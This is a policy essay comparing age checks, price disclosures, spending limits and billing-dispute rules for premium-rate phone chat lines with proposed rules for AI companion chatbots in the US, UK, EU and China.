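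China's draft rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025, left services open by default but required providers to be able to recognise minors, move suspected minors into a restricted mode and let them appeal. Chinese internet accounts already depend on phone numbers tied to a real identity, which makes a user's age easier to establish than in America. But, as with the telephone, the check can fail because the account may belong to a parent.

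The European Union does not generally require age checks for AI companions. Its AI Act requires chatbot providers to make clear that users are dealing with a machine, and bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, but it does not require companion providers to find out which users are children. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, unless parents agree to earlier use, but its resolution has no legal force. Italy went further that autumn by requiring parental consent before children under 14 use AI.

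### The constitutional test since Sable

In the telephone cases, the government had to show that no less restrictive rule would protect children, a test called strict scrutiny. In June 2025, the Supreme Court applied a less demanding test in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors.

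Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, began with the long-standing rule that a state may keep material that is obscene for children away from them, even though adults have a right to it. He reasoned that this power includes the ordinary means of using it, such as requiring proof of age, so the burden on adults is incidental. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law survives if it advances an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The state does not have to choose the least restrictive method. Thomas distinguished Sable because Congress had banned the messages for adults, whereas Texas only required adults to prove their age.

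Justice Elena Kagan, for the three dissenters, thought Texas might have won under strict scrutiny, but that the Court should have applied it. Her reasons were that the law singled out speech for its content and required adults to identify themselves before seeing something they had a right to see. The Second Circuit had raised the same concern about identification in 1986, when it preferred home blocking to a list of callers.

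If Paxton had been the law in 1990, the dispute over opt-out blocking would have mattered much less. Judge Patterson's argument against the Helms Amendment was that opt-out blocking was less burdensome, and under Paxton the existence of a less burdensome alternative is no longer enough to strike down a law. An age check on a chatbot's sexually explicit features should therefore be fairly safe in court if the law covers only material that is obscene for minors. The old category of "indecent" speech was broader, and a law covering every flirtation or frank discussion of sex would stretch the precedent.

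*Paxton* depends on minors having no right to the material, but no rule denies them a right to friendly speech such as flattery, expressions of affection or a chatbot's opinions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court refused to create a new First Amendment exception for violent video games. It applied strict scrutiny and struck down California's ban on selling them to minors. A challenger to New York's law would argue that it similarly restricts minors' access to emotional conversation, and also makes adults prove their age to have such conversations.

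New York has two plausible defenses of its law. The first is that the law regulates a product's design, such as its memory, rather than the ideas the product expresses. This argument is stronger for memory than for opinions and compliments, which the law defines by what the chatbot's output conveys. The second is that a chatbot's output may not be speech. In May 2025, in a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's death, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was protected speech. The closest Supreme Court case is unpromising for New York. In August 2025 the Court let Mississippi enforce age checks for social media during a lawsuit, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional.

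### How often the checks are wrong

New York's attorney general has now put numbers on Justice Scalia's question of how few children is few enough. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the highest share of minors whom an approved method may mistake for adults:

| Age of minor | Highest permitted share mistaken for adults |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
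| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

If equal numbers of teenagers of each age from 13 to 17 took the check, a method at these limits would pass 5.6% of them as adults. A survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that 52% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used AI companions at least a few times a month (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). Out of every 100,000 teenagers, 52,000 would be regular users, and about 2,900 of those would pass as adults. Even a check that only just meets the new rules would be far stricter than New York's opt-out blocking, which left almost every line open.

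These are legal ceilings, and the error rates of products are harder to find. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's measurement laboratory, tested six programs that estimate age from faces. On a large set of visa photographs, the best was off by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in 2014. Errors were usually larger for women. In 2025 Australia's national broadcaster, ABC, reported early results from a government trial with school pupils, in which estimates were within 18 months of the true age only 85% of the time.

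A program with an average error of three years can't enforce an exact cut-off at 18, so providers set the threshold higher. Suppose a program's errors averaged 3.1 years and followed a bell curve around the true age. To stay within New York's limits, it would have to require an apparent age of about 23, which would exclude roughly three-quarters of 20-year-olds. A program with half the error could use a threshold of about 19 and a half but would still exclude about three in ten. Those adults would have to prove their age another way, probably with an identity document.

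*As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, criticises New York for setting no limit on how many adults a method may reject. Companies can therefore satisfy the rules with a crude tool that errs towards refusal. The missing limit matters less for companion companies than for free social networks, because a companion company loses a subscription with each adult it rejects. The commentary also notes that a provider may presume a user is an adult if every method it offers gives an inconclusive result and it does not otherwise know that the user is a minor. If the same presumption carries over to chatbots, access that is blocked by default could be granted to users whose age is still in doubt. The published error limits also exclude inconclusive results, so a method could look accurate and still fail to classify many teenagers.

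Inferring age from conversation is the age check most specific to chatbots. OpenAI began using it in ChatGPT in early 2026, giving the teenage version to users whose age it could not confidently determine. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. If that rate held at every age, it would exceed New York's limits for everyone under 17. OpenAI could presumably lower the rate by requiring more certainty before classing a user as an adult, but it would then treat more adults as children. Companion apps may infer age somewhat more accurately than a general assistant because their users talk about their own lives, though a teenager who wants romance has a strong reason to pretend to be an adult.

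### How users get round them

New York also requires age checks to detect at least 98% of attempts at circumvention. KGI objects that such a rate means little without a list of the tricks the testers tried. A check that catches 98% of printed photographs may miss every teenager who asks an older brother to look into the camera. When Britain's rules took effect in July 2025, users quickly found that a face check on the chat service Discord accepted a character from the video game *Death Stranding*, a trick no one had thought to test for.

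Other users avoid the check altogether. New York's chatbot law covers anyone physically in the state, but providers generally judge location from an internet address, and a virtual private network (VPN) can make a phone in Brooklyn appear to be in Toronto. Ofcom reported that British use of VPN apps more than doubled after the July 2025 rules and then fell back. Its figures do not separate children from adults who disliked handing over identification.

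Users moving to services without age checks is probably the larger problem. David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in American states before and after those states required age checks on pornography sites. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The study measured searches rather than visits and could not tell minors from adults. Even so, about as much interest appears to have moved elsewhere as disappeared. In 1990, a child could similarly dial an adult line in another area code, although that call at least appeared on a bill.

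*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, lists age verification among the ineffective methods that chatbot bills have copied from social media. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that checks stop many casual users and few determined ones, much as the federal prosecutor in Sable expected of access codes. How much the checks achieve depends on which teenagers come to harm. A curious 13-year-old may give up at the first face scan, but a 16-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for a year is attached to it in a way that callers seldom were to telephone recordings, and so has a strong reason to get around the check.

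### What the checks expose

A household that blocked the 970 prefix told the phone company only that it did not want sexual calls. An adult who takes an age check may have to provide an image of their face or passport, which a companion service could store alongside their sexual and emotional confidences. The trade association NetChoice represents technology companies that would bear the cost of New York's social media rules, but it is right to call the rules a privacy risk for everyone, because adults must give up information so that services can screen out minors.

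In October 2025 Discord disclosed that attackers had gained access to images of government identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users through a company that handled its customer support. Many had sent the images to appeal a decision that they were too young. Even when an age check deletes face scans immediately, adults it wrongly rejects still have to send a document to appeal, so more wrong rejections mean more documents collected. In July 2025 attackers had taken about 72,000 images from Tea, a dating safety app for women, including some 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted for verification. Tea had promised in its privacy policy to delete verification selfies immediately after use.

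New York's chatbot law also requires companies to delete age-check data promptly, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company complies until data leaks. The KGI commentary notes that the attorney general's rules don't require the certification reports or the companies' own evaluations to be public, so outsiders will learn little about errors in the checks or about the data companies keep.

One remedy is to check fewer people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed this for social media in its comments on New York's draft rules (EPIC, 2025). A platform would turn the restricted features off for everyone and check age only when a user asked to turn them on. This is nearly the same as opt-in access, and the chatbot law permits it. It would spare most users of a general assistant from age checks, because they want help with tasks such as spreadsheets, not a romantic chatbot.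 It would do little at a companion app, where nearly every customer wants the restricted features.

A second remedy is a cryptographic digital credential, issued by a bank or a government, that proves its holder is over 18. A well-designed one reveals nothing else to the chatbot company and does not show the issuer where the holder used it. This addresses the Second Circuit's concern about a list of callers. But an adult can still lend the credential, or the phone that holds it, to a child.

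### What a credit card or PIN proves now

The FCC accepted credit cards as an age check in 1984 because banks seldom gave them to children. Reading out a valid number proved only that some adult had an account and that the caller knew its number, so a child could pass the check with a parent's card. The main protection came afterwards, when the charge appeared on the parent's statement and the parent could ask about it.

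American payment cards are now weaker evidence of age. Parents can get debit and prepaid cards for primary school children, and many banks let a minor use a parent's credit account with a card in the minor's own name. In 2007 Judge Lowell Reed struck down a federal law that let websites rely on cards to screen out minors, finding that a card did not reliably show age. But a seller can now usually tell from a card number's first digits whether the card is credit, debit or prepaid, and can refuse the kinds that children hold. Many banks also send the cardholder an alert within seconds of a charge, which telephone customers such as Clester Jones never got.

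Ofcom accepts a credit card as proof of age, but not a debit card, because banks in Britain issue credit cards only to adults. A check there may also require the cardholder to approve it in a banking app. This shows that the cardholder agreed at that moment, which reading out a card number over the telephone never did, but it does not show who will talk to the companion afterwards. Billing a companion subscription to a credit card is therefore a tolerable age check in Britain and a poor one in the United States, and it does not cover free services in either country.

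BT gave its PIN to the customer who held the phone account. The PIN showed that this customer had asked for access, but anyone in the house who learned it could call. California's age signal has a similar weakness, because someone sets an age once and every app relies on it from then on. Phones have become more personal, so the signal describes the actual user more often than a household PIN did. It fails when a parent hands down an old phone without changing the account, or when a teenager set up the account with a false birthday.

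The FCC's access code had one advantage over both, because callers had to enter it before every message. New York's chatbot statute does not require a provider to repeat the check, and a companion app usually stays logged in for months. To match the 1985 rule, a provider could require the phone's fingerprint or face lock before opening a sexual conversation. That would stop a younger brother who had borrowed the phone, with almost no loss of privacy, because the phone does the matching and sends no image to the company. It would not stop a child whose own fingerprint is registered on a parent's phone.

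Companion companies will probably lose fewer customers to age checks than British chat lines lost to the PIN. A face scan takes less than a minute, with no form to post, and a user who already has a favourite character has more reason to persist than a man who dialled on impulse. But people are still reluctant to be identified. When Louisiana began requiring age checks in 2023, Pornhub, one of the few large sites to comply, said that its traffic there fell by about 80%. Some of the lost visitors were children, and many adults went to sites without age checks.

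## Price announcements, spending reminders and call limits

Age checks do not protect adults from spending more than they intended. Callers to paid lines could not see the charge building up as they talked. American regulators mostly tried to ensure that callers knew the price before paying anything. British regulators also made providers interrupt calls that were becoming expensive and end them once the charge reached a set limit.

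### The price in the advertisement

In the 1992 Act, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to write rules for pay-per-call services. The resulting 900-Number Rule took effect on 1 November 1993. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Pursuant to the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (1998) describes what providers had to do, beginning with their advertisements.

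In print and on television, a provider had to show the price in numerals beside the 900 number, at least half the size of the number itself. On television the price had to stay on screen as long as the number did, and the announcer usually had to say it once. On radio the price had to follow the first mention of the number. The provider could not rush the price, distract the audience from it, or broadcast tones that would dial the number if a viewer held a telephone up to the television.

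A provider that charged by the minute had to advertise the rate and any minimum charge. If it knew the length of the programme in advance, it also had to advertise the total. In a guide for providers, FTC staff gave the example of a ten-minute recording at $2.95 a minute, whose advertisement had to show a total of $29.50. A live conversation has no fixed length, so a chat line did not have to advertise a total. Callers had to work out for themselves that half an hour at $2.95 a minute would cost $88.50.

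The rule banned advertising to children under 12, except for genuinely educational services. An advertisement broke the ban if more than half of its audience was under 12. If audience figures did not settle the matter, the FTC considered features of the advertisement such as its language, the age of its models and whether it used cartoon characters or themes like dinosaurs and Santa Claus. A homework helpline staffed by qualified people could count as educational, but a recorded message from a cartoon character could not, even if it included a few facts.

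Providers could advertise to teenagers as long as they made clear that anyone under 18 needed a parent's permission to call. FTC staff warned that "must be 18 to call" did not meet this requirement.

The test based on audience suits a magazine or a television programme better than a social media feed, where each user sees different advertisements. A regulator could instead ask a platform how old it believes the recipients of a companion app's advertisement are. The test based on content is easier to apply to companion apps, since many of their characters are animated.

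### The free preamble

A caller who dialled a 900 number first heard a preamble, a free message in which the provider had to:

1. give its name and describe the service;
2. state the price in the same detail as in the advertisement;
3. tell callers under 18 that they needed a parent's permission;
4. explain that charges would begin three seconds after a tone, and that anyone who hung up before then would pay nothing.

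The provider then played the tone, waited three seconds and began charging. Callers who stayed on did not pay for the preamble.

This procedure treated silence as agreement. The rule also let callers accept the charge by pressing a key, in which case the provider could skip the three-second wait. FTC staff insisted that callers know that pressing the key committed them to pay, so a provider could not simply invite them to "press one" to hear the service.

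Calls that could not cost more than $2 needed no preamble, so a provider charging 50 cents a minute could avoid it by disconnecting every caller after four minutes. This optional cutoff was the closest the American rule came to forced release, the automatic disconnection of a call at a set cost or length.

Regular callers could bypass the preamble, for example by pressing a key. The provider had to give the required information before describing the bypass, so nobody could use it on a first call. It also had to switch the bypass off for at least 30 days after raising the price or changing the nature of the service. A weekly caller would hear the new price about four times in that period, but someone who called every two months might miss it.

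The rule did not cover local 976 numbers, calls charged to most credit cards, or services sold under a presubscription agreement, in which the customer accepts the price and terms before paying. To qualify, the provider had to disclose the agreement's terms, promise notice of price changes, and require an identification number or similar safeguard to keep out people who had not signed up. A companion app with a password and a clear subscription page would meet most of these conditions, so a literal copy of the American rule might not cover it.

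On calls the rule did cover, the provider did not have to mention the cost again after the three seconds had passed. A caller could accept the rate and talk for two hours without a reminder.

### Warnings and cut-offs in Britain

In 1986 BT began cutting off calls to its teenage chat service after ten minutes. At Talkabout's rates, ten minutes cost between about 37p and £1.37. Teenagers could dial again, so the limit slowed spending but didn't stop it. At the highest rate, running up a quarterly bill of £1,000 would have taken more than 700 full-length calls, or about eight a day. A separate British proposal would have warned callers each time they spent another £10 and left them to decide whether to keep talking.

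By the late 1990s Britain had a forced release, or automatic cut-off, at £30 for calls to live services such as sexual lines. In 2015 PhonepayPlus, which then regulated premium-rate services day to day under Ofcom's supervision, raised the limit to £45. Ofcom's *Approval of the PhonepayPlus Code of Practice (thirteenth Edition)* (2015) says that the old limit had stood for more than 16 years and that the increase roughly matched inflation.

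Ofcom was also raising the maximum price of these calls from £1.28 a minute to £3 before tax, or from about £1.54 to £3.60 with tax. A caller paying the maximum price would reach the new, higher spending limit for a call in 12.5 minutes, compared with about 20 minutes to reach the old limit at the old price.

PhonepayPlus added two steps to offset this. The provider had to tell callers when they had spent £15, and at about £30 it could continue the call only if the caller actively agreed. AIME, a trade association, wanted the reminders to be based on time instead of money, and to be unobtrusive so that they would not spoil the call. Ofcom agreed with PhonepayPlus that they should be based on money, because callers needed to know what they were spending more than how long they had talked. Two other industry respondents, Mobjizz and Action 4, argued that adults should decide for themselves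 how to spend their money. Ofcom replied that live services could be compulsive and that callers found it hard to keep track of the cost.

The current rules come from Ofcom's *Regulation of Premium Rate Services Order 2024*, which took effect in February 2025. They cover paid calls to chat lines, sexual services, live entertainment and professional advice. When a caller's spending reaches £15, the provider must tell them how much they have spent. At £30 it must tell them again and stop charging unless they expressly agree to continue. At £40 it must stop charging for that call.

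The previous code required providers to disconnect the call at £40. Ofcom dropped this requirement because a provider might let the conversation continue free of charge, though it expected most to hang up (*The future regulation of phone-paid services*, 2024). The £40 limit covers only the provider's charge, and the caller's phone company adds an access charge that continues for as long as the call does. Under the draft order, the count towards the limit restarted if the caller dialled again, and Ofcom made only minor wording changes to this part before adopting it.

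The order has different rules for text services, which it calls "virtual chat" when customers exchange written messages or pictures, not recorded voices. Each time a customer spends another £10, the provider must send a free text message showing the amount spent and how to stop. This message must be separate from the chat and from any advertising. Action 4 worried about sending these notices in the middle of a conversation, but Ofcom thought the gaps between messages left enough time. The £40 limit does not apply to virtual chat, so an adult who ignores every notice can keep spending.

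British regulators have found it harder to settle what advertisements must include. PhonepayPlus had planned to keep a rule requiring television advertisements to give the price both on screen and aloud for services above a set cost. Advertisers objected that they typically bought ten-second slots, and in 2015 PhonepayPlus withdrew the rule until it had reviewed the evidence. The FTC had addressed the same problem by waiving the spoken price in advertisements of 15 seconds or less that did not read out the phone number. British radio advertisements must now include the price if a call generally costs 50p or more, according to Radiocentre's *Premium Rate & 0800 Phone Services*.

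### Whether callers spent less

There is little evidence that these measures reduced spending. The best test of the American preamble would be the share of callers who hung up before the tone. A phone company could have counted those calls, but nobody seems to have published a figure.

In Britain, PhonepayPlus found that 91% of consumers welcomed spending caps. This does not show that caps worked. People may like a limit because they never expect to reach it, and the survey did not measure what happened to the heaviest callers.

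A better clue comes from services that charge for connecting callers to another organisation. Since September 2023 they have been subject to a £40 limit per call. By May 2024, 95% of calls under the new limit had carried a one-off charge, which cannot exceed £6, instead of a charge by the minute. Ofcom also reported that the number of calls and the harm to consumers had fallen significantly. If the limit caused providers to switch to one-off charges, it worked by changing how they charged rather than by persuading callers to hang up. But Ofcom gave no figure for one-off charges before the limit, and it linked a fall in revenue both to new rules for these services and to businesses moving online. Callers also had no wish to prolong these calls, so the result may not apply to chat lines.

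Ofcom credits the previous regulator with a large fall in complaints about premium-rate services generally. Over the same years, Apple, Google and the big broadcasters came to dominate a market once made up of small firms, and customers moved from phone calls to app purchases. These changes would probably have reduced complaints even if callers had ignored every warning.

The clearest evidence of failure concerns children. Before 2015 the British code limited a single purchase from a children's service to about £3 but set no monthly limit. PhonepayPlus still received complaints about bills above £1,000, which would have taken more than 300 purchases within the limit. Some providers may have broken the rule, but even if they all obeyed it, a child could keep buying.

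### The rules applied to a call, a subscription and credits

The effect of a spending reminder depends on how fast the charge builds up. The table shows when a caller would reach each British spending threshold at £1.50 a minute and at £3.60 a minute, the maximum price including tax after the 2015 change.

| Amount spent | What happens | At £1.50 a minute | At £3.60 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | Warning, under the early proposal | 6 min 40 s | 2 min 47 s |
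| £15 | Notice | 10 min | 4 min 10 s |
| £30 | Cut-off under the old rule; now charges stop unless the caller agrees | 20 min | 8 min 20 s |
| £40 | Charges stop | 26 min 40 s | 11 min 7 s |

Someone who made one call a day at £1.50 a minute and talked for 14.8 minutes, as long as the average Maoxiang user spends in the app, would pay £22.20 per call. They would hear the £15 notice every day but never reach the £30 step, and after 30 days they would owe £666 without the provider having broken any rule.

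None of these steps would affect a companion app that charges a flat monthly fee. If the fee is £10, five hours of talking in an evening adds nothing to the bill, so the total never reaches a threshold during a conversation. Unlike callers to a chat line, the user knows in advance what the month will cost, so the flat fee already solves the problem that the reminders addressed, even if the user is talking far more than they want to.

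People with subscriptions tend to overspend differently, by continuing to pay for something they no longer use. The 2024 order requires providers to remind customers about subscriptions charged to a phone bill. If a subscription has no end date, the reminder must come in the two weeks before each anniversary. Other British subscriptions will come under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Its subscription rules, which the government plans to start on 1 January 2027 (Anthony Collins, *Consumer rights*), also require renewal reminders (Burbidge 2024, *DMCC*). These mainly help people who have stopped using a service, whereas reminders on chat lines protected heavy users.

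Message credits are more like telephone minutes. If a companion company charges 5p a message and a user sends two a minute, the user spends 10p a minute, reaching the £10 warning after 100 minutes and the £40 limit after 6 hours 40 minutes. Few people would reach either in one sitting, but someone who sent messages at that rate for 15 minutes a day would spend £45 a month. If the company instead counted spending across all sessions and gave a warning at every £10, this user would see one about once a week.

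Companies usually sell credits in bundles, so a warning that appears after a user has spent £10 of credits on messages can only discourage the next purchase. A warning would be more useful just before payment, when the app could show how much the user has spent that month. British customers who charge credits to a phone bill should already receive a receipt after each charge, but a receipt for £5 does not show that it was the ninth that month.

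Credits also hide the price, because a user has to convert units such as Maoxiang's "cat food" into money to know what a reply costs. An equivalent of the American advertising rule would put the price in money beside the price in units, in characters at least half as large. The 30-day suspension of the bypass would also be useful, because many apps let a returning customer buy with one tap, much as the bypass lets a repeat caller skip the preamble. A company that doubled the units charged per reply would then have to bring back the full price screen for 30 days, even if the price of a bundle had not changed.

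The preamble would be less useful for companion AI than it was on the telephone. A new caller heard the price before the conversation began and could hang up without losing anything. A companion AI company can offer free conversation for weeks and ask for money only once the user has become fond of the character. The price may be clear by then, but the user will find it harder to refuse.

### What a monthly cap would add

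Every British limit on adult calls applies to one call at a time. Someone who spent £40 on a single call every evening would pay £1,200 over 30 days, with a reminder each night and no limit on the total. A monthly spending cap would still apply when the caller hung up and dialled again.

Britain introduced a monthly spending cap for children's services in 2015. PhonepayPlus had considered £12 and £20. In its survey, 88% of respondents supported a monthly cap, and a quarter of parents favoured about £20, which was close to average pocket money. PhonepayPlus chose £20, with a limit of £5 on each purchase, and the 2024 order keeps both figures. Subscriptions for children may cost no more than £5 a month.

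Several companies warned that the cap would be hard to enforce because it applied to each service separately. A child could spend £20 on one service and then move to another, and only the phone networks could see the total. Similarly, a companion AI company can add up what one account has spent, but it cannot see what the user pays a rival or whether they have opened a second account.

For a flat subscription, a monthly cap adds nothing unless the company also sells extras. It would matter most to heavy buyers of credits. The Maoxiang user who spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months would have reached a £20 monthly cap after a little over half of an average month's spending. But £20 has no obvious justification for adults, since pocket money is no guide to what an adult can afford. A company could ask each customer to choose a monthly limit before their first purchase and make them wait a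 day or more to raise it. This would answer much of the objection that adults should control their own spending, and customers would choose the limit at a calmer moment than the middle of a conversation.

### Reminders that the companion is a machine

Companion AI laws also require reminders, but these concern the nature of the service or the length of use. New York's first companion law requires providers to tell every user that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243 requires break reminders for minors at the same interval. China's draft rules of December 2025 would require break reminders every two hours.

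A chat-line caller who hears that they have spent £15 would otherwise have had to time the call and work out the cost. Most adults who download a companion app presumably know that it is software, so a reminder of that adds little. The reminder is more useful for young children, for people who are confused, and on services where chatbots and people appear side by side. In these cases it matters most at the start, before the user has formed a mistaken belief.

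A break reminder is closer to a spending reminder, because people easily lose track of time. AIME's proposal to remind callers of time instead of money made little sense on a line that charged by the minute. On a flat subscription, only time adds up, so the argument Ofcom accepted in 2015 now supports reminders based on time.

The intervals are very long, however. At £1.50 a minute, three hours on a chat line would cost £270, but a British provider would have to notify the caller after ten minutes, ask for consent after 20 and stop charging before 27. The average Maoxiang user would take about twelve days to spend three hours in the app, and would never see a reminder that appeared only after three continuous hours. If the count restarts whenever the user closes the app, someone who exchanges messages all day in short bursts may never see one either. A reminder based on total daily use would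 reach that person, just as a monthly cap covers repeated calls.

What happens after a reminder matters as much as its timing. At £30, a British provider must stop charging unless the caller agrees to continue, so silence ends the charges. A chatbot user can ignore a break reminder and keep typing. California's Adam's Law goes further by setting session and daily time limits, which amount to a forced release with a cumulative limit. British chat-line rules have never given adults that protection. Because the limits restrict time directly, they work even when an extra hour is free.

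The telephone rules also covered how providers delivered price and spending information. The FTC barred anything in an advertisement that contradicted or weakened the price disclosure, and Ofcom requires virtual chat providers to send spending notices separately from the conversation. A companion could undermine a reminder by delivering it in character. It could tell the user to take a break and add that it will be lonely until they return, or announce that they have spent £30 and thank them for the presents. A rule for companions would need to require a plain notice outside the chat and forbid the character from commenting on it.

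## Disputed charges, refunds and compensation funds

A price announcement protects only the person who hears it. When a child, a visitor or a night-shift employee made the call, the subscriber first learned the price from the bill. American law mostly left subscribers to pay for such calls but gave them detailed rights to dispute incorrect bills. Britain made chat-line companies pay into a compensation fund, and live group chat lines then disappeared.

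### Contesting a 900 charge

Congress set up the American dispute procedure in the same 1992 Act that led to the free preamble. Whoever sent the bill, usually a phone company, had to handle eight kinds of "billing error", which the FTC's *Complying with the 900-Number Rule* (2013) explains for businesses. They included a charge for a call nobody had made from that telephone, a call billed as longer than it was, a price above the announced one, a service the provider had misdescribed, and a charge resulting from a supposedly free 800 call. A customer could also ask for more evidence that a call had taken place.

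Under federal law, calls by a child or visitor did not count as billing errors, and neither did disappointment with the service. Even if a father in Clester Jones's position had proved that his 15-year-old son made every call, the bill would still have counted as correct.

For complaints that did count, the procedure ran as follows:

1. The customer gave notice within 60 days of the first bill that showed the error, by telephone or in writing, as the billing company chose.
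2. The company acknowledged the notice in writing within 40 days, unless it had already settled the matter.
3. Within two billing cycles, and never more than 90 days, it either corrected the bill or explained why the bill was right, with documents if the customer asked for them.
4. Until then the customer could withhold the disputed amount, and nobody could try to collect it or report the customer to a credit agency.

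A company that broke these rules lost the right to collect up to $50 of the charge for each disputed call, even if the customer owed the money. It would lose all $360 on twelve disputed calls at $30 each, but only $50 on a single $360 call. The penalty fell only on the company at fault, so a phone company's missed deadline did not stop the provider from pursuing the debt itself.

Parents had some indirect ways to avoid paying. Asking for evidence of the calls suspended collection of the debt for up to 90 days. A provider could not bill for a call that broke the FTC's rules, so a parent could refuse to pay if the preamble left out the warning about parental permission. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulation of carrier offering of pay-per-call services*, phone companies also had to refund subscribers they had billed for programmes found to have broken the law. A state could also require providers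 to waive charges for mistaken or unauthorised calls once. In such a state, a parent who had first tried in good faith to settle with the provider could withhold payment and rely on the waiver if sued.

### The ban on disconnection

Before the 1992 Act, a family that could not pay for sex-line calls could lose its telephone service, as the Jones family did. The Act barred phone companies from cutting off local or long-distance service over unpaid pay-per-call charges. The provider could still pursue the debt through a collector or in court, but it could no longer rely on the threat of disconnection. Since few providers would sue over $30, the ban probably made small 900-number debts hard to collect from anyone determined not to pay.

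Providers complained that phone companies forgave charges too easily, which let the same customers call, dispute the bill and call again. This is believable, because cancelling a charge pleased the phone company's customer and the provider usually bore the loss, as it had in New York. The Act also let the billing company credit a customer without investigating, which was cheaper than answering the complaint.

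Congress had foreseen some of this and told the FCC to find ways to protect companies against non-payment of legitimate charges. The FCC allowed phone companies and providers to block customers who had left such charges unpaid. But they could not block a customer merely for disputing a bill, and a phone company that forgave every charge without investigating never established which ones were legitimate. A customer who repeatedly disputed charges could therefore avoid being blocked unless the provider kept its own records. The provider could also try to collect a charge that the phone company had forgiven, and the phone company had to warn the customer about this.

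It is unclear how many customers abused the system. Unpaid calls were already a serious cost to at least one provider in 1989, when subscribers had fewer rights. Congress also let phone companies recover their costs of complying with the Act from providers, but not from ordinary telephone customers, so providers paid for a complaints system they did not run.

### Talkabout's suspension and the 1989 inquiry

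The British argument for compensation began with BT's own chat service, Talkabout. In 1986, alongside the monitors and the ten-minute limit, BT began playing callers a recorded message giving the price. Complaints fell at first but rose again in late 1987. When staff from Oftel, then the telecommunications regulator, rang the teenage line in early 1988, they still heard foul language and callers arranging to meet.

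In February 1988 Geoffrey Dickens told Parliament about a 16-year-old constituent who had played truant since Christmas to talk on BT's Talkabout service and had destroyed the phone bills as they arrived. His parents owed more than £1,000 for the quarter. Dickens argued that BT should pay part of the bill because it had introduced a service parents did not want their children to use. The minister John Butcher replied that Oftel had also heard that Talkabout helped lonely and disabled people (Hansard). By early March BT had suspended the service, but private companies' chat lines kept running, as the Labour MP Terry Lewis complained (Hansard).

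Sir Bryan Carsberg, the head of Oftel, first tried to persuade BT to give the person paying the bill control over access to premium-rate services. When this failed, he referred the matter to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission in July 1988 (Hansard, 1990). The Commission concluded in *Chatline and Message Services* (1989) that customers had too little control over which services people could reach from their telephones and over the cost. It did not think the harm justified the "virtual cessation" of chat lines. It proposed changes to BT's licence, to last until modern exchanges could give customers the control they lacked.

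One of its recommendations was a compensation scheme for chat lines but not for recorded services, as a minister later confirmed in Hansard (1991). The distinction makes sense if the aim was to deal with the largest bills, because a group conversation can continue long after a recording would have ended. Lewis cited bills of £4,000 and £5,000 and a record of £7,000. At the standard daytime price of 38p a minute, £7,000 bought about 307 hours of talk, or more than three hours a day for three months.

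BT went further than the Commission and cut off the private chat lines altogether, though two radio archive records disagree about when. LBC/IRN's *Chatines banned by BT* (1989), dated Friday 3 February, reports that BT agreed to end the lines from noon on Monday. A second LBC/IRN record with the same title, dated Friday 3 March, also gives noon on Monday but describes the closure as a suspension pending the inquiry. The inquiry had finished by March, since Lewis dated its report to January and the National Archives dates its copy to February. The two records probably describe one announcement, with the wrong month on the second, so the lines most likely closed on Monday 6 February 1989. Chat-line operators took legal action, which was still going on in January 1990.

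### How the compensation fund worked

Carsberg announced new controls on 17 November 1989. From 8 December, BT could carry group chat lines and live one-to-one services only if they followed a code of practice that Carsberg accepted, or had a specific exemption (Hansard (1989)). Oftel approved a code for each type of service on 7 December. Both codes required providers to pay into a fund large enough to compensate subscribers who faced large bills because someone had used their telephone without permission.

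ICSTIS, the committee that supervised premium-rate services, administered the codes and was funded by the phone networks. An adjudicator, Sir John Bailey, decided the claims. If he found no firm evidence either way, he was normally supposed to give the customer the benefit of the doubt. The main reason for paying a British subscriber was a child's secret calls, which did not count as a billing error in America. Chat-line providers had to keep tape recordings of conversations for six months, and these could have shown whether a disputed call came from a child.

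Lewis, who had campaigned against premium-rate services since 1986, opposed the fund. He argued that a service was not worth having if it needed a compensation scheme to make it legitimate, and that the industry had devised the scheme to protect itself. He also believed that chat lines could survive only if people "steal calls" at home or at work. He cited a firm in the responsible minister's constituency that had received a £19,000 bill because of one employee's obsession with chat lines.

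Any shared fund would have been vulnerable to the fraud that Lewis described. A dishonest provider could pay someone to break into an office, dial its chat line and leave the telephone off the hook for hours. Lewis said that courts had concluded two such cases in the previous three weeks. In UK Parliament's *Telephone Premium Services Criminal Activity* (1991), a motion that Lewis proposed, MPs alleged that the police were well aware of a major conspiracy against business subscribers. If the fund repaid the victim, the dishonest provider could keep its share of the charge while its competitors paid for the refund. To prevent this, the fund would have had to recover each refund from the provider that had received the money.

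The fund could help only subscribers who knew about it. According to *British Telecom's failure to honour undertakings* (1991), a UK Parliament motion signed by 32 MPs, BT had promised in early 1990 to describe the scheme in its May bills. The MPs said that by November 1991 BT had still not done so, and that its billing offices did not admit to aggrieved customers that the scheme existed. The accusation came from the industry's critics, again led by Lewis, but BT earned money from the calls and so had a reason to stay quiet.

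### A price or a ban?

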